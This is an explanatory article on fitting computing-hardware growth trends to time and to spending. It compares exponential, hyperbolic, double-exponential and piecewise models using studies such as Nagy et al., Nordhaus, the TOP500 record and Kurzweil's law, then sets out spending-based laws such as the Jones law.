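# Fitting hardware growth trends to time and spending, and detecting a change in the law of growth

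## Hardware trends, spending and what a change of regime means

A hardware trend describes how one property of computing equipment changes from year to year. The property may be the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip or the speed of a whole machine. Often it is price-performance, the computing performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this for graphics processors. It divides the number of arithmetic operations a processor can perform each second by the processor's price in 2024 dollars.

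Many of these properties have improved at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades, and for some the rate has increased. Spending rose over the same period, as chip makers paid for increasingly expensive factories and their customers bought more and larger machines. This makes the trends hard to interpret, because improvement that seems to come with time may be partly due to higher spending.

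Analysts usually fit hardware trends only to devices that set a record. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) likewise defines a long-term trend by the devices that no earlier device had beaten, across a whole technology rather than within one company or product generation. A cheap, slow chip released last year therefore does not count as a step backwards.

### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

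Transistor counts have risen from a few dozen per chip to many billions. On an ordinary chart, all but the last few years would look flat and close to zero. A logarithmic scale gives equal multiples equal distances, so the step from 10 to 100 takes as much room as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that a straight line on such a chart means a constant growth rate. Faster growth makes the line steeper, and a slowdown bends it towards the horizontal.

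The growth rate, written g, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. If g is constant, a quantity that starts at y₀ reaches

y(t) = y₀ · exp(g · t)

after t years. It doubles when g · t equals ln 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 / g. Take a current figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40, so the growth rate is 0.40 a year and price-performance doubles about every 1.7 years.

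Growth rates are easier to combine than doubling times, because when two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If the speed of each processor grows at 0.37 a year and the number of processors in a machine grows at 0.25 a year, the machine's combined speed grows at 0.62 a year.

### Four shapes of growth

The doubling time is also the easiest way to tell the common growth curves apart. When the growth rate changes over time, the doubling time at any moment is 0.693 divided by the growth rate at that moment.

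In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same. In double-exponential growth the growth rate grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero, at which point the curve goes to infinity. A piecewise exponential is two or more exponentials joined at break dates, so its doubling time is constant between breaks and changes abruptly at each one.

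Every curve in the table below starts at 1 with a doubling time of two years, a growth rate of about 0.35 a year. The three accelerating curves all reach a doubling time of one year by year 30, but they accelerate in different ways.

| Shape | Doubling time | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 years throughout | 32 | 1,024 | 33 thousand |
| Double-exponential | Halves every 30 years | 49 | 6,700 | 3.3 million |
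| Hyperbolic | Falls in a straight line to zero at year 60 | 44 | 4,600 | 1.8 million |
| Piecewise exponential | 2 years until year 15, then 1 year | 32 | 5,800 | 5.9 million |

By year 30 the plain exponential is far behind, but the other three curves are within a factor of about three of one another after growing a millionfold or more. The hyperbola is the lowest of the three, although it will reach infinity in another thirty years and the others never will. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted all four shapes to historical records and had the same difficulty, because the curves lay close together over the period with data and diverged widely beyond it. They also point out that infinite performance is physically impossible, so a technology on a hyperbolic path must leave it before the critical date, even if nobody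 can say what form the change will take.

Piecewise growth can slow down as well as speed up. Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quotes a textbook account of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. For about twenty years, the capacity of a new memory chip quadrupled every three years, a growth rate of 0.46 per year. From 1998 it doubled only every two years (0.35), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once (0.17). On a logarithmic chart, this looks like three straight segments, each flatter than the one before.

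### Moore's law

The best-known hardware trend began as a claim about costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that putting more components on one chip makes each component cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any date, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, saw that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the line in his first draft ran through only five points.

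Ten years later he revised the rate, with reasoning that anticipates much of what analysts now do with such trends. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its parts. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these made a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what he called "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected the first two to continue. Designers had already filled most of the wasted space, however, so he expected at most another factor of four from the third. Without it growth had to slow, and he suggested a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This is fairly consistent with his own numbers, since a 640-fold rise over sixteen years is a growth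 rate of 0.40, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

The two-year version became the standard one. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of the transistors on an integrated circuit every two years "with minimal rise in cost". This version has no term for what the industry spends to keep the trend going. That spending has grown quickly. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011), a survey of exponential trends, lists "Rock's law", under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while a source that Nagy and colleagues quote puts the doubling time at three years. On either estimate, factory cost has grown exponentially along with the transistor count, but a chart of transistors against time leaves out the cost.

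### Makers, buyers, flows and stocks

"Spending on hardware" can mean spending by hardware makers or by buyers. Makers spend on research, chip design and factories, which affects how good the next generation of chips will be. Buyers spend on finished chips and machines, which determines how much hardware ends up in a laboratory or a data centre. Price-performance depends mainly on makers' spending. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer depends on both, because a government can buy a faster machine by ordering more processors. The two kinds of spending are connected, since makers fund much of their research from earlier sales.

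Published figures do not always make clear which kind they measure. Epoch AI's data on AI chip sales counts the price that the final customer pays, not the maker's production cost, so the total measures buyers' spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the AI developer Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

That figure is a flow, an amount spent within a period. A stock is what has accumulated by a given date, with or without a deduction for equipment that has worn out or become obsolete. Hardware capacity can also be measured either way. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the capacity installed in 2024. If the stock tripled and owners retired very little, about two thirds of the capacity in place at the end of 2025 had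 been installed that year.

Flows and stocks can behave differently when growth stops. Suppose buyers spend $1 billion on machines every year. The flow's growth rate is zero from the start, but with no depreciation the stock reaches $10 billion after ten years and grows by another 10% in the following year. After twenty years it grows by 5%. If a quarter of the stock becomes obsolete each year, it levels off at $4 billion, where new purchases only replace the machines that drop out. A budget freeze therefore affects the performance trend at once if performance depends on the flow of research money, but gradually, over years, if it depends on accumulated research.

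### When a trend bends

The law of growth is the equation that gives the growth rate of performance as a function of time, spending and current performance. In a change of law, this equation takes a new form or new coefficients. In a change of spending path, the equation stays the same but spending starts to grow at a different rate. A regime is a period in which both the law and the pattern of spending are stable. Either kind of change ends the regime and can bend the trend.

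Some bends in a growth trend have a fairly clear cause. In 1975, Moore forecast a change in the law of growth because one technical source of growth was running out. Processor clock speed, the rate at which a chip steps through its operations, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, which Rieber attributes to physics, while transistor counts kept rising. A trend can also be disturbed when neither the technology nor research spending has changed direction. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed hard-drive factories, and the price of storage rose for a while.

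Usually the cause is less obvious. Suppose that the growth rate of some technology is proportional to yearly research spending, and that this spending doubles every thirty years. The growth rate then doubles every thirty years as well, which gives the double-exponential row of the table. In year 30 the budget stops growing and stays where it is. The growth rate stays where it is too, at 0.69 a year, and from then on performance doubles every year without getting any faster. On a logarithmic chart a line that had been curving upwards becomes straight. Double-exponential growth has given way to simple exponential growth, and the law has not changed at all. (Ray Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) derives double-exponential growth in much this way, from resources that grow exponentially.)

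Now suppose the budget keeps growing after year 30, but each extra dollar achieves less, by exactly enough to hold the growth rate at 0.69. This is a change of law, yet it produces the same performance as the freeze in every year. No statistical method can distinguish the two histories from performance figures alone, however many there are. Detecting that anything changed also takes time. Ten years after the freeze, performance is about 2.4 times lower than it would have been on the old path, which is a small gap given that performance has by then grown more than a billionfold.

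Supercomputers provide a real example of a change in the law of growth. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest machines twice a year since 1993, by their speed at solving a large system of linear equations. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found that performance on the list grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008, after which the machine in last place improved only 1.55-fold a year. Over eleven years, that is the difference between a thousandfold gain and a hundredfold one. In new systems without specialised processors, they found that performance per processor grew 1.45-fold a year throughout, but the number of processors per system grew 1.29-fold a year before 2008 and only 1.07-fold afterwards. Measured in natural logarithms, the annual growth rate fell by about 0.21 for total performance and about 0.19 for the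 processor count, so nearly all of the slowdown came from buyers adding processors more slowly.

Processor counts alone do not show whether budgets had stopped growing. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, wrote that the slowdown had "no definitive cause". He noted that the average machine now stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008, which suggests that owners were putting off replacements. He also noted that electricity bills left them less to spend on hardware, and suspected that chips were improving more slowly. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested that customers might be holding on to their budgets until a promised new class of machine arrived. The 2008 recession is another possible cause, but the slower growth continued long after it ended.

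In 2019, The Next Platform reported that Strohmaier had given a technical explanation, the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors needed proportionately less power, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip of a given size without making it run hotter. The technical and financial explanations may well describe the same chain of events. Once power use no longer falls in proportion to transistor size, a centre with a fixed electricity budget can run fewer chips than it had planned, and its processor count stalls.

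The choice of explanation matters most for forecasts. If a trend slowed because budgets levelled off, new money could restore the old pace, but if the law changed, the same money will buy less than it used to. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the first explanation to future AI progress. It assumes that the length of task an AI system can complete will keep growing in a fixed ratio to the computing power its developer uses, so when growth in computing power slows around 2028 in its projection, progress slows in proportion. The predicted slowdown comes entirely from computing power, and it depends on a ratio from past data still holding once conditions have changed.

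## Fitting the trend to time alone

The simplest model of a hardware trend treats performance as a function of the date alone. It needs only each machine's performance and the date it appeared, so analysts can apply it to mechanical calculators as easily as to modern chips. These data are enough to show that growth has accelerated over the long run, but it is much harder to work out which accelerating curve the trend follows.

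### Six series of records

Nagy and colleagues used six series that Koh and Magee published in 2006, covering three functions: information storage, information transmission and calculation. For each function, one series measures physical performance (storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, or calculations per second) and the other measures what a dollar buys, in 2004 prices. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The series span changes of technology, from punched cards to magnetic tape and then magnetic and optical disks for storage, and from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits for calculation.

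Every point in the series is a record, and many years have no observation. Using only records makes these gaps less serious, because researchers need to find only the best machines.

Koh and Magee had concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance:

ln y(t) = α + β · t + ε(t)

Here β is the growth rate, and the error ε(t) is the distance between the record and the line. The regression assumes that the trend is straight, and that the errors are independent, have the same spread throughout, and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues examined the errors and found that the first two assumptions failed. They kept the other two and built a model in which the trend could bend and neighbouring errors could be related.

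### A trend that can bend

For the bend they borrowed a family of curves from the Box-Cox transformation, a standard statistical tool named after its two inventors. The family has one extra parameter, the shape parameter λ:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + β · t))^(1/λ) if λ is not zero

y(t) = exp(α + β · t) if λ is zero

When λ is 1, performance grows by the same amount each year. As λ falls towards zero, the curve changes smoothly into an exponential, and below zero it becomes a hyperbola. A researcher can therefore estimate λ from the data and then check whether zero is a plausible value, which would mean that exponential growth is consistent with the data.

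The meaning of λ is clearer from the growth rate, which one gets by differentiating ln y:

g = β / (1 + λ(α + β · t)) = β · y^(−λ)

If λ is negative, the growth rate rises with performance. With a λ of −0.1, for example, every tenfold improvement in performance raises the growth rate by 26%. The doubling time changes linearly over time, with a slope of 0.693 · λ, so in this example it shortens by about 25 days each year. The doubling time reaches zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when the fitted curve goes to infinity.

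Their second change concerned the errors. If one record lies above the trend, the next one probably does too, since it often builds on the same advance. Nagy and colleagues tried several ways of describing this and chose the one that fitted best:

Cov(ε(t), ε(t′)) = σ² · exp(−|t − t′| / ρ)

The variance σ² measures how widely the errors spread, and ρ is the number of years over which the correlation between them fades. If ρ were five years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.82 and errors ten years apart a correlation of 0.14. This correlation matters for detecting a bend, because five good records in a row look like strong evidence of faster growth if their errors are independent, but much weaker evidence if they share the same lucky error.

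Even with this allowance, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount in all six series. Doubling times had shortened, and a constant growth rate did not fit. The standard errors on the dates at which the curves would reach infinity were so large that Nagy and colleagues considered any timing meaningless.

They also offered a possible reason for such curves. Suppose a record-breaking device needs many separate advances and can appear only once engineers have finished the slowest of them. Statistical theory gives three standard distributions for the date of that last step. If the costs of independent technologies add up, each distribution implies a growth curve. When the steps have a latest possible finishing date, λ is negative and performance goes to infinity on that date. The other two distributions give exponential growth and slower-than-exponential growth. The argument therefore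 allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, so its sign has to be determined from data.

### Comparing the curves

A hyperbola is only one way for growth to speed up. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a piecewise exponential with one break, at a date τ:

ln y(t) = α + β · t + γ · (t − τ) · I(t > τ) + ε(t)

The indicator I is 0 up to the break and 1 after it. The growth rate is β before τ and β + γ afterwards, and the two pieces meet at τ, so performance itself does not jump. Their third candidate was the double exponential:

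ln y(t) = ζ + exp(η + θ · t) + ε(t)

In this equation the growth rate is θ · exp(η + θ · t), which itself grows at the constant rate θ.

A curve with more parameters can bend to fit almost anything, so comparing raw fit would favour the most flexible one. Two standard scores add a penalty for each parameter. These are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

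AIC = 2k − 2 · ln L

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. A lower score is better. With 50 data points, an extra parameter must make the data about 2.7 times as probable to improve the AIC and about seven times as probable to improve the BIC. Nagy and colleagues preferred the BIC because it penalizes extra parameters more heavily, although both gave similar results. Counting the two parameters of the error model, the simple exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six.

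The piecewise exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all but raw bandwidth, and the double exponential had a worse one than the hyperbola in four. These differences were too small to support a ranking, and Nagy and colleagues could not reject either the hyperbola or the piecewise exponential in favour of the other. They put the double exponential third "in a very close race" but added that it might still give the best forecasts.

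Only the simple exponential fit clearly worse than the other models. The evidence against it includes the estimates of λ and a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how often a second segment would improve the fit as much as it did if the true trend were a single exponential. The improvement was statistically significant in all six series. An ordinary test of this kind overstates significance when the researcher has searched for the best break date, and formal break tests correct for the search. The estimates of λ involve no break date, so the case against the exponential does not depend on the likelihood-ratio test.

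Many analysts nevertheless still use the exponential. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, published nine years later, describes the long-run improvement of individual technologies as exponential and lists Koh and Magee's study among its evidence. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a series that follows one technology for a few decades may be too short and noisy to show a slow fall in the doubling time, whereas the six series follow a function, such as storage, through several technologies and in most cases for more than a century.

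### A break around the Second World War

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) found one large break in a trend that others had seen as a smooth curve. He collected data on 253 computing devices, including machines that had set no record. His scale of computing power gives a score of one to a person calculating by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

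Almost all of that fall came after the war. Nordhaus applied a Chow test, which checks whether a regression's coefficients differ before and after a given date. The best-fitting break was in 1944, although the neighbouring years fitted nearly as well. He then let the growth rate change in 1945 and every ten years afterwards. The table shows his results as growth in price-performance.

| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
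|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.1 years |

The break in 1945 is probably real, though there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the early data are poor. Nordhaus considered price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. But over 45 years, a threefold error changes the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, far less than the jump of 0.445 in 1945. Second, he measured early machines mainly by how fast they added and later ones by broader tests, and he changed measures at around 1944, close to the break. However, he found that addition speed alone grew at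 nearly the same rate as his index between 1900 and 1978. He also had a modern computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and found it 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion on his index.

The trend after 1945 is less clear. The growth rate fell for forty years, jumped, and then fell again. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 were statistically significant. The slowdown of 1975 just missed the usual threshold for significance, and Nordhaus could not establish its timing or cause. A comparison of the typical machine of each decade showed growth slowing from the 1960s onwards.

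The same table supports different accounts depending on the years chosen. Data starting in 1900 show a great acceleration, data from 1945 to 1985 alone suggest a technology that is slowing down, and the twenty years after 1975 look like the start of explosive growth. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", and for this reason they let the fitting procedure choose the break date. They still declined to treat the resulting dates as technological revolutions, and they doubted that a piecewise curve would forecast well. Nothing in the equation rules out another break next year.

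### Kurzweil's curve and the hardware of 2023

Ray Kurzweil chose the double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he fitted it to calculating machines of the twentieth century, with S as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and it is what makes the growth rate rise, by a factor of 3.4 each century. Differentiating the natural logarithm of S gives

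g = 0.169 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100)

In 2000 the power of 3.4 equals one, so the growth rate is 0.575 a year and the doubling time is about 1.2 years. The table gives values for other dates.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 years |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 0.84 years |

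Kurzweil drew attention to the 2023 value because he had estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to simulate the functions of a human brain. The 2023 value is also a fair test of the curve, since he published the curve in 2005 using data from the previous century.

Hardware fell well short of the curve. A 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, lists five figures for processors on sale that year. Four are between 5 × 10^13 and 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. The highest, for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, is 1.3 × 10^14, which is about one-eightieth of the curve's value for 2023 and a level the curve had passed in 2017.

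The size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation, because processors can do more calculations each second with short, rough numbers than with long, precise ones. The H100 figure is for short, 8-bit numbers. At 32 bits, a common standard for scientific and graphics work, the cheap AMD RX 7600 graphics card delivers about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second per $1,000, which puts the gap at about 140-fold. A commenter pointed out that the table understates Nvidia's RTX 4090 card, because it lists the card's speed at general-purpose arithmetic. The card's specialised matrix circuits can in theory perform about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or twice that if they skip zeros. At the listed price of $1,600, that is 4 to 8 × 10^14 per $1,000. Even the highest of these figures is about 13 times below the curve.

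A plain exponential that starts from the curve's value for 2000 and holds the curve's growth rate at 0.575 reaches 1.4 × 10^15 in 2023. The most generous figure for the RTX 4090 is within a factor of two of that projection, but all five figures in the post's table are at least ten times lower than the projection. If hardware was on the curve in 2000, its growth since then has at best kept a constant rate and may well have slowed. In *Trends in Computing (2011)*, Blok reports something similar for computer components, whose prices he began tracking in the 1990s. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that the trends were already showing "a dramatic slowdown" by 2021.

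### Ten times or a thousand times by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* uses a chart of Kurzweil's, with the RX 7600 added, to argue that the long trend still holds. On a chart covering more than twenty powers of ten, a hundredfold shortfall takes up less than a tenth of the height, so the new point can look close to the line even when it is far below the value given by Kurzweil's equation.

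The post is mainly about the forecast for 2030. Recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years, which imply a roughly tenfold rise in price-performance over seven years. The post's own accelerating curve, fitted by eye, has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and implies a rise of about 1,000-fold. Its author described both numbers as rough, and the second is on the high side. Kurzweil's equation rises 260-fold over the same seven years, still more than twenty times the exponential forecast, but this assumes that hardware starts on the curve. The H100 was below it, so price-performance would have to rise about 20,000-fold to rejoin the curve by 2030.

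The post argues for the larger number because short data series cover a single type of hardware. Each type, such as the graphics processor, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A trend fitted to its later years will look slow and will miss the growth from whatever replaces it. The post argues that anyone who had extrapolated an exponential during the past century would have forecast too little growth. It accepts that 2023 might be the year when no replacement arrived, but does not bet against a curve that had held for 123 years.

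Several commenters objected to the double exponential. One asked what theoretical reason there was for it and pointed out that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the trend concerns price as well as speed, and that mass production can make chips cheaper without making them faster. This is true, but only up to a limit. Another commenter cited reports that profit made up 80–90% of the price of Nvidia's chips, and suggested that real competition might improve price-performance up to tenfold. A former chip designer answered that such figures may leave out the costs of testing, packaging and research. He added that AMD, which made the card on the chart, had earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue and had little room to cut prices. In any case, cutting profit margins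 would raise price-performance once, rather than produce a growth rate that keeps rising.

The same chip designer had the most direct evidence against acceleration. Using published lists of the cheapest computing power, he found that price-performance improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold took nine years, and the one after that took eleven. The growth rate thus fell from 0.77 a year to 0.51 and then to 0.42. He expected growth somewhat slower than exponential to continue, possibly with help from AI systems in chip design. The slowdown may again be the flattening of a single type of hardware, and data ending in 2023 cannot rule this out, but more recent data do not show a return to the curve. Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips since 2023 is 0.40 a year, about half of what Kurzweil's equation requires. If that rate lasts from 2023 to 2030, the total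 gain will be about 16 times.

### Why a close fit does not settle the form

Neither side of that dispute could have won it by fitting the past more closely. The reason lies in how similar the accelerating curves are. In a double exponential, the growth rate rises in proportion to itself, and in a hyperbola it rises in proportion to its own square:

Double exponential: dg/dt = θ · g

Hyperbola: dg/dt = −λ · g²

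For any chosen date, setting θ equal to −λ · g gives the two curves the same growth rate and the same acceleration on that date. They differ only in how fast the acceleration changes, which has little effect for decades.

Suppose that both curves have a growth rate of 0.35 on the chosen date and that θ is 0.023. From forty years before that date to twenty years after it, performance rises more than 50-million-fold, yet the two curves never differ by more than a factor of about 2.2. Historical estimates for a single early machine can differ by more than that, and refitting the curves to the whole period would bring them closer still, so past data can hardly distinguish them. After another twenty years, the hyperbola is about 5 million times higher than the double exponential and about three years from becoming infinite.

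Additional historical data help less than one might expect, because errors that last for years make neighbouring records partly redundant, and a longer series brings in older machines with less reliable figures. A huge total improvement does not show whether the doubling time was constant, since curves of many shapes can pass through the same two points. Rieber describes an exchange in which Kurzweil replied to Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of exponential claims about computing, by comparing two computers. A machine Kurzweil had used in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second, while one he had recently bought for $2,000 ran a billion. The comparison shows only that computers had improved enormously, which Tuomi had not denied.

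A better test is to fit each curve to the earlier data and see how well it forecasts the later data. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, did this for infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. They combined speed, range, projectile mass and rate of fire into one index and fitted five growth curves to more than 120 weapons over 800 years. All five fitted well, explaining between 94% and 96% of the variation. A piecewise exponential with a break in 1832 had the closest fit and the best BIC. When they used only the data available in 1800 or 1900 to forecast what came later, the piecewise curve had an average error of 15%, worse than the simple exponential's 13%. A forecaster in 1800 could not have known about a break in 1832. The best forecasts, with errors of about 11%, came from the double exponential and from a curve whose growth rate rises linearly.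 The difference between these two was again negligible, and Kott and colleagues chose the latter.

Tests on later data also show how quickly forecasts get worse. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly with the forecasting horizon, so each further year adds more to the logarithmic error than the one before.

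Hidden-data tests still assume that the conditions behind the trend will continue. Every equation in this section has the date as its only input, so extrapolating it also extrapolates the earlier growth in spending and everything else that drove the trend.

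## Equations that make growth depend on spending

A trend fitted to dates alone cannot show what would have happened on a smaller budget. To show that, the equation must include spending as a separate input. Three equations do so, and they differ most in what they predict when a budget stops growing. Under Kurzweil's law, performance keeps growing at a constant rate. Under the Jones law, the growth rate falls towards zero. Under the log-linear equation, growth slows but settles at a positive rate.

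### Kurzweil's law

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* starts from the idea that computers help people to design better computers. V is price-performance, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. The simplest version of the model has two equations:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

The first equation makes the price-performance of computers proportional to knowledge, W, and the second makes the rate at which knowledge increases proportional to price-performance. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁ · c₂ · W, so knowledge and price-performance both grow exponentially at the rate c₁ · c₂. Kurzweil considers the first equation cautious, because independent innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm together improve performance by more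 than the sum of their separate improvements.

Money comes in through N, the resources deployed for computation. In an earlier version of the model, Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined N more plainly as expenditure. Since V is the computing power that one unit of money buys, N · V is all the computing power that the world's spending buys, and knowledge now grows in proportion to that total:

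dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Replacing V with c₁ · W and dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate, which is the same for knowledge and for price-performance:

g = c₁ · c₂ · N

The growth rate is proportional to the level of spending. If N is constant, g is constant and growth is exponential. If N grows exponentially at a rate s, g also grows exponentially at s, and growth is double-exponential. Adding up the growth rate over time gives the full curve, where V₀ and g₀ are the starting values:

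V(t) = V₀ · exp((g₀ / s) · (exp(s · t) − 1))

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, which simplifies to an exponential of t². *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeats this form and calls it double-exponential, but an exponential of t² grows more slowly than a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, as it would if spending grew linearly. The 2005 appendix has the correct form.

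Neither version uses data on spending. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially, so fitting his curve tests only the shape of the growth, not the explanation for it.

The law does badly on a rough check. The growth rate of Kurzweil's fitted curve rises 3.4-fold in a century. If the growth rate is proportional to spending, spending must also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the resources available for computation at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At that growth rate, spending would have been roughly $280 billion in 1900, when the leading data-processing machines were the electromechanical tabulators of the US census. Spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year, so each extra dollar must have raised the growth rate by less than the one before.

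### The Jones law

The economist Charles Jones built such diminishing returns into a law of growth in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(dA/dt) / A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the level of a technology, I is the amount of research and development, and θ is a constant. Jones meant A to be the productivity of a whole economy, but other researchers have since applied the equation to computing hardware, farming and medicine. (The letters β and λ have nothing to do with the β and λ in Nagy and colleagues' regression.)

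The exponent λ describes how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's results, which economists call the "stepping-on-toes" effect. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves, which they call the "fishing-out" effect. If β is 0.2, every tenfold improvement cuts the growth rate that a given effort can produce by 37%.

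If β is 0 and λ is 1, the equation reduces to g = θ · I. This is Kurzweil's law, with θ in place of c₁ · c₂ and I in place of N. Paul Romer also assumed this relationship in his influential 1990 model of economic growth. However, Kurzweil's N is the world's spending on computation, mostly by buyers, whereas I is normally the makers' research effort. If β and λ are both 0, the growth rate is θ regardless of spending, and the law becomes the plain exponential trend in time.

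To see what the law implies for other values, take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate. With s again as the growth rate of spending, the result is

(dg/dt) / g = λ · s − β · g

Rising budgets push the growth rate up, and progress itself pulls it down. Suppose first that spending grows exponentially, so that s is constant. The two effects cancel when

g = λ · s / β

The technology's growth rate g rises when it is below λ/β times the growth rate of spending and falls when it is above, so the technology ends up growing exponentially at that rate. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort.

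Growth can approach this rate very slowly. When growth is close to this rate, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of about λ · s a year. With λ at 1 and spending growing at 3% a year, closing half of the gap takes 23 years. A technology that starts well below its long-run rate can therefore accelerate for decades before settling into exponential growth, even though its budget grew by 3% every year and the law never changed. On a chart, this would look much like double-exponential growth giving way to simple exponential growth.

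Now suppose that spending is constant. The term λ · s disappears and leaves dg/dt = −β · g², which has the solution

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

This is power-law growth. In the long run, performance rises in proportion to elapsed time raised to the power 1/β, which is the fifth power if β is 0.2. Performance keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

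These constant-spending curves are the family that Nagy and colleagues fitted, with β as the shape parameter. The fitted value was negative in all six of their series. If spending had been constant, a negative β would mean that progress made further progress easier. But spending rose, and rising spending can speed up growth even when β is positive. The sign of a shape parameter estimated without spending data therefore does not show whether ideas were becoming easier or harder to find.

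### Time and accumulated spending

The third equation is the easiest to fit, because it is an ordinary straight-line regression in logarithms:

ln y = a + b · t + c · ln Q

Performance is y, and Q is the stock of spending accumulated by date t. The coefficient b covers improvement that comes with time whatever the industry spends, for example from discoveries in other fields. The coefficient c is an elasticity: 1% more accumulated spending goes with c% more performance. Differentiating gives the growth rate, with q as the growth rate of the stock:

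g = b + c · q

If c is 0, only the date matters, and the equation describes a steady exponential trend like Moore's law. If b is 0, only accumulated experience matters. This is Wright's law, which goes back to a study of the cost of aeroplanes. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) writes it as

performance = B · (cumulative number produced)^w

Wright's law counts units where the log-linear equation counts dollars, but the form is the same, and w plays the part of c.

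The Jones law with λ equal to 1 is also a special case. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time, as Erdil and colleagues do for any value of λ, gives

(A(t)^β − A(0)^β) / β = θ · (research spending between 0 and t)

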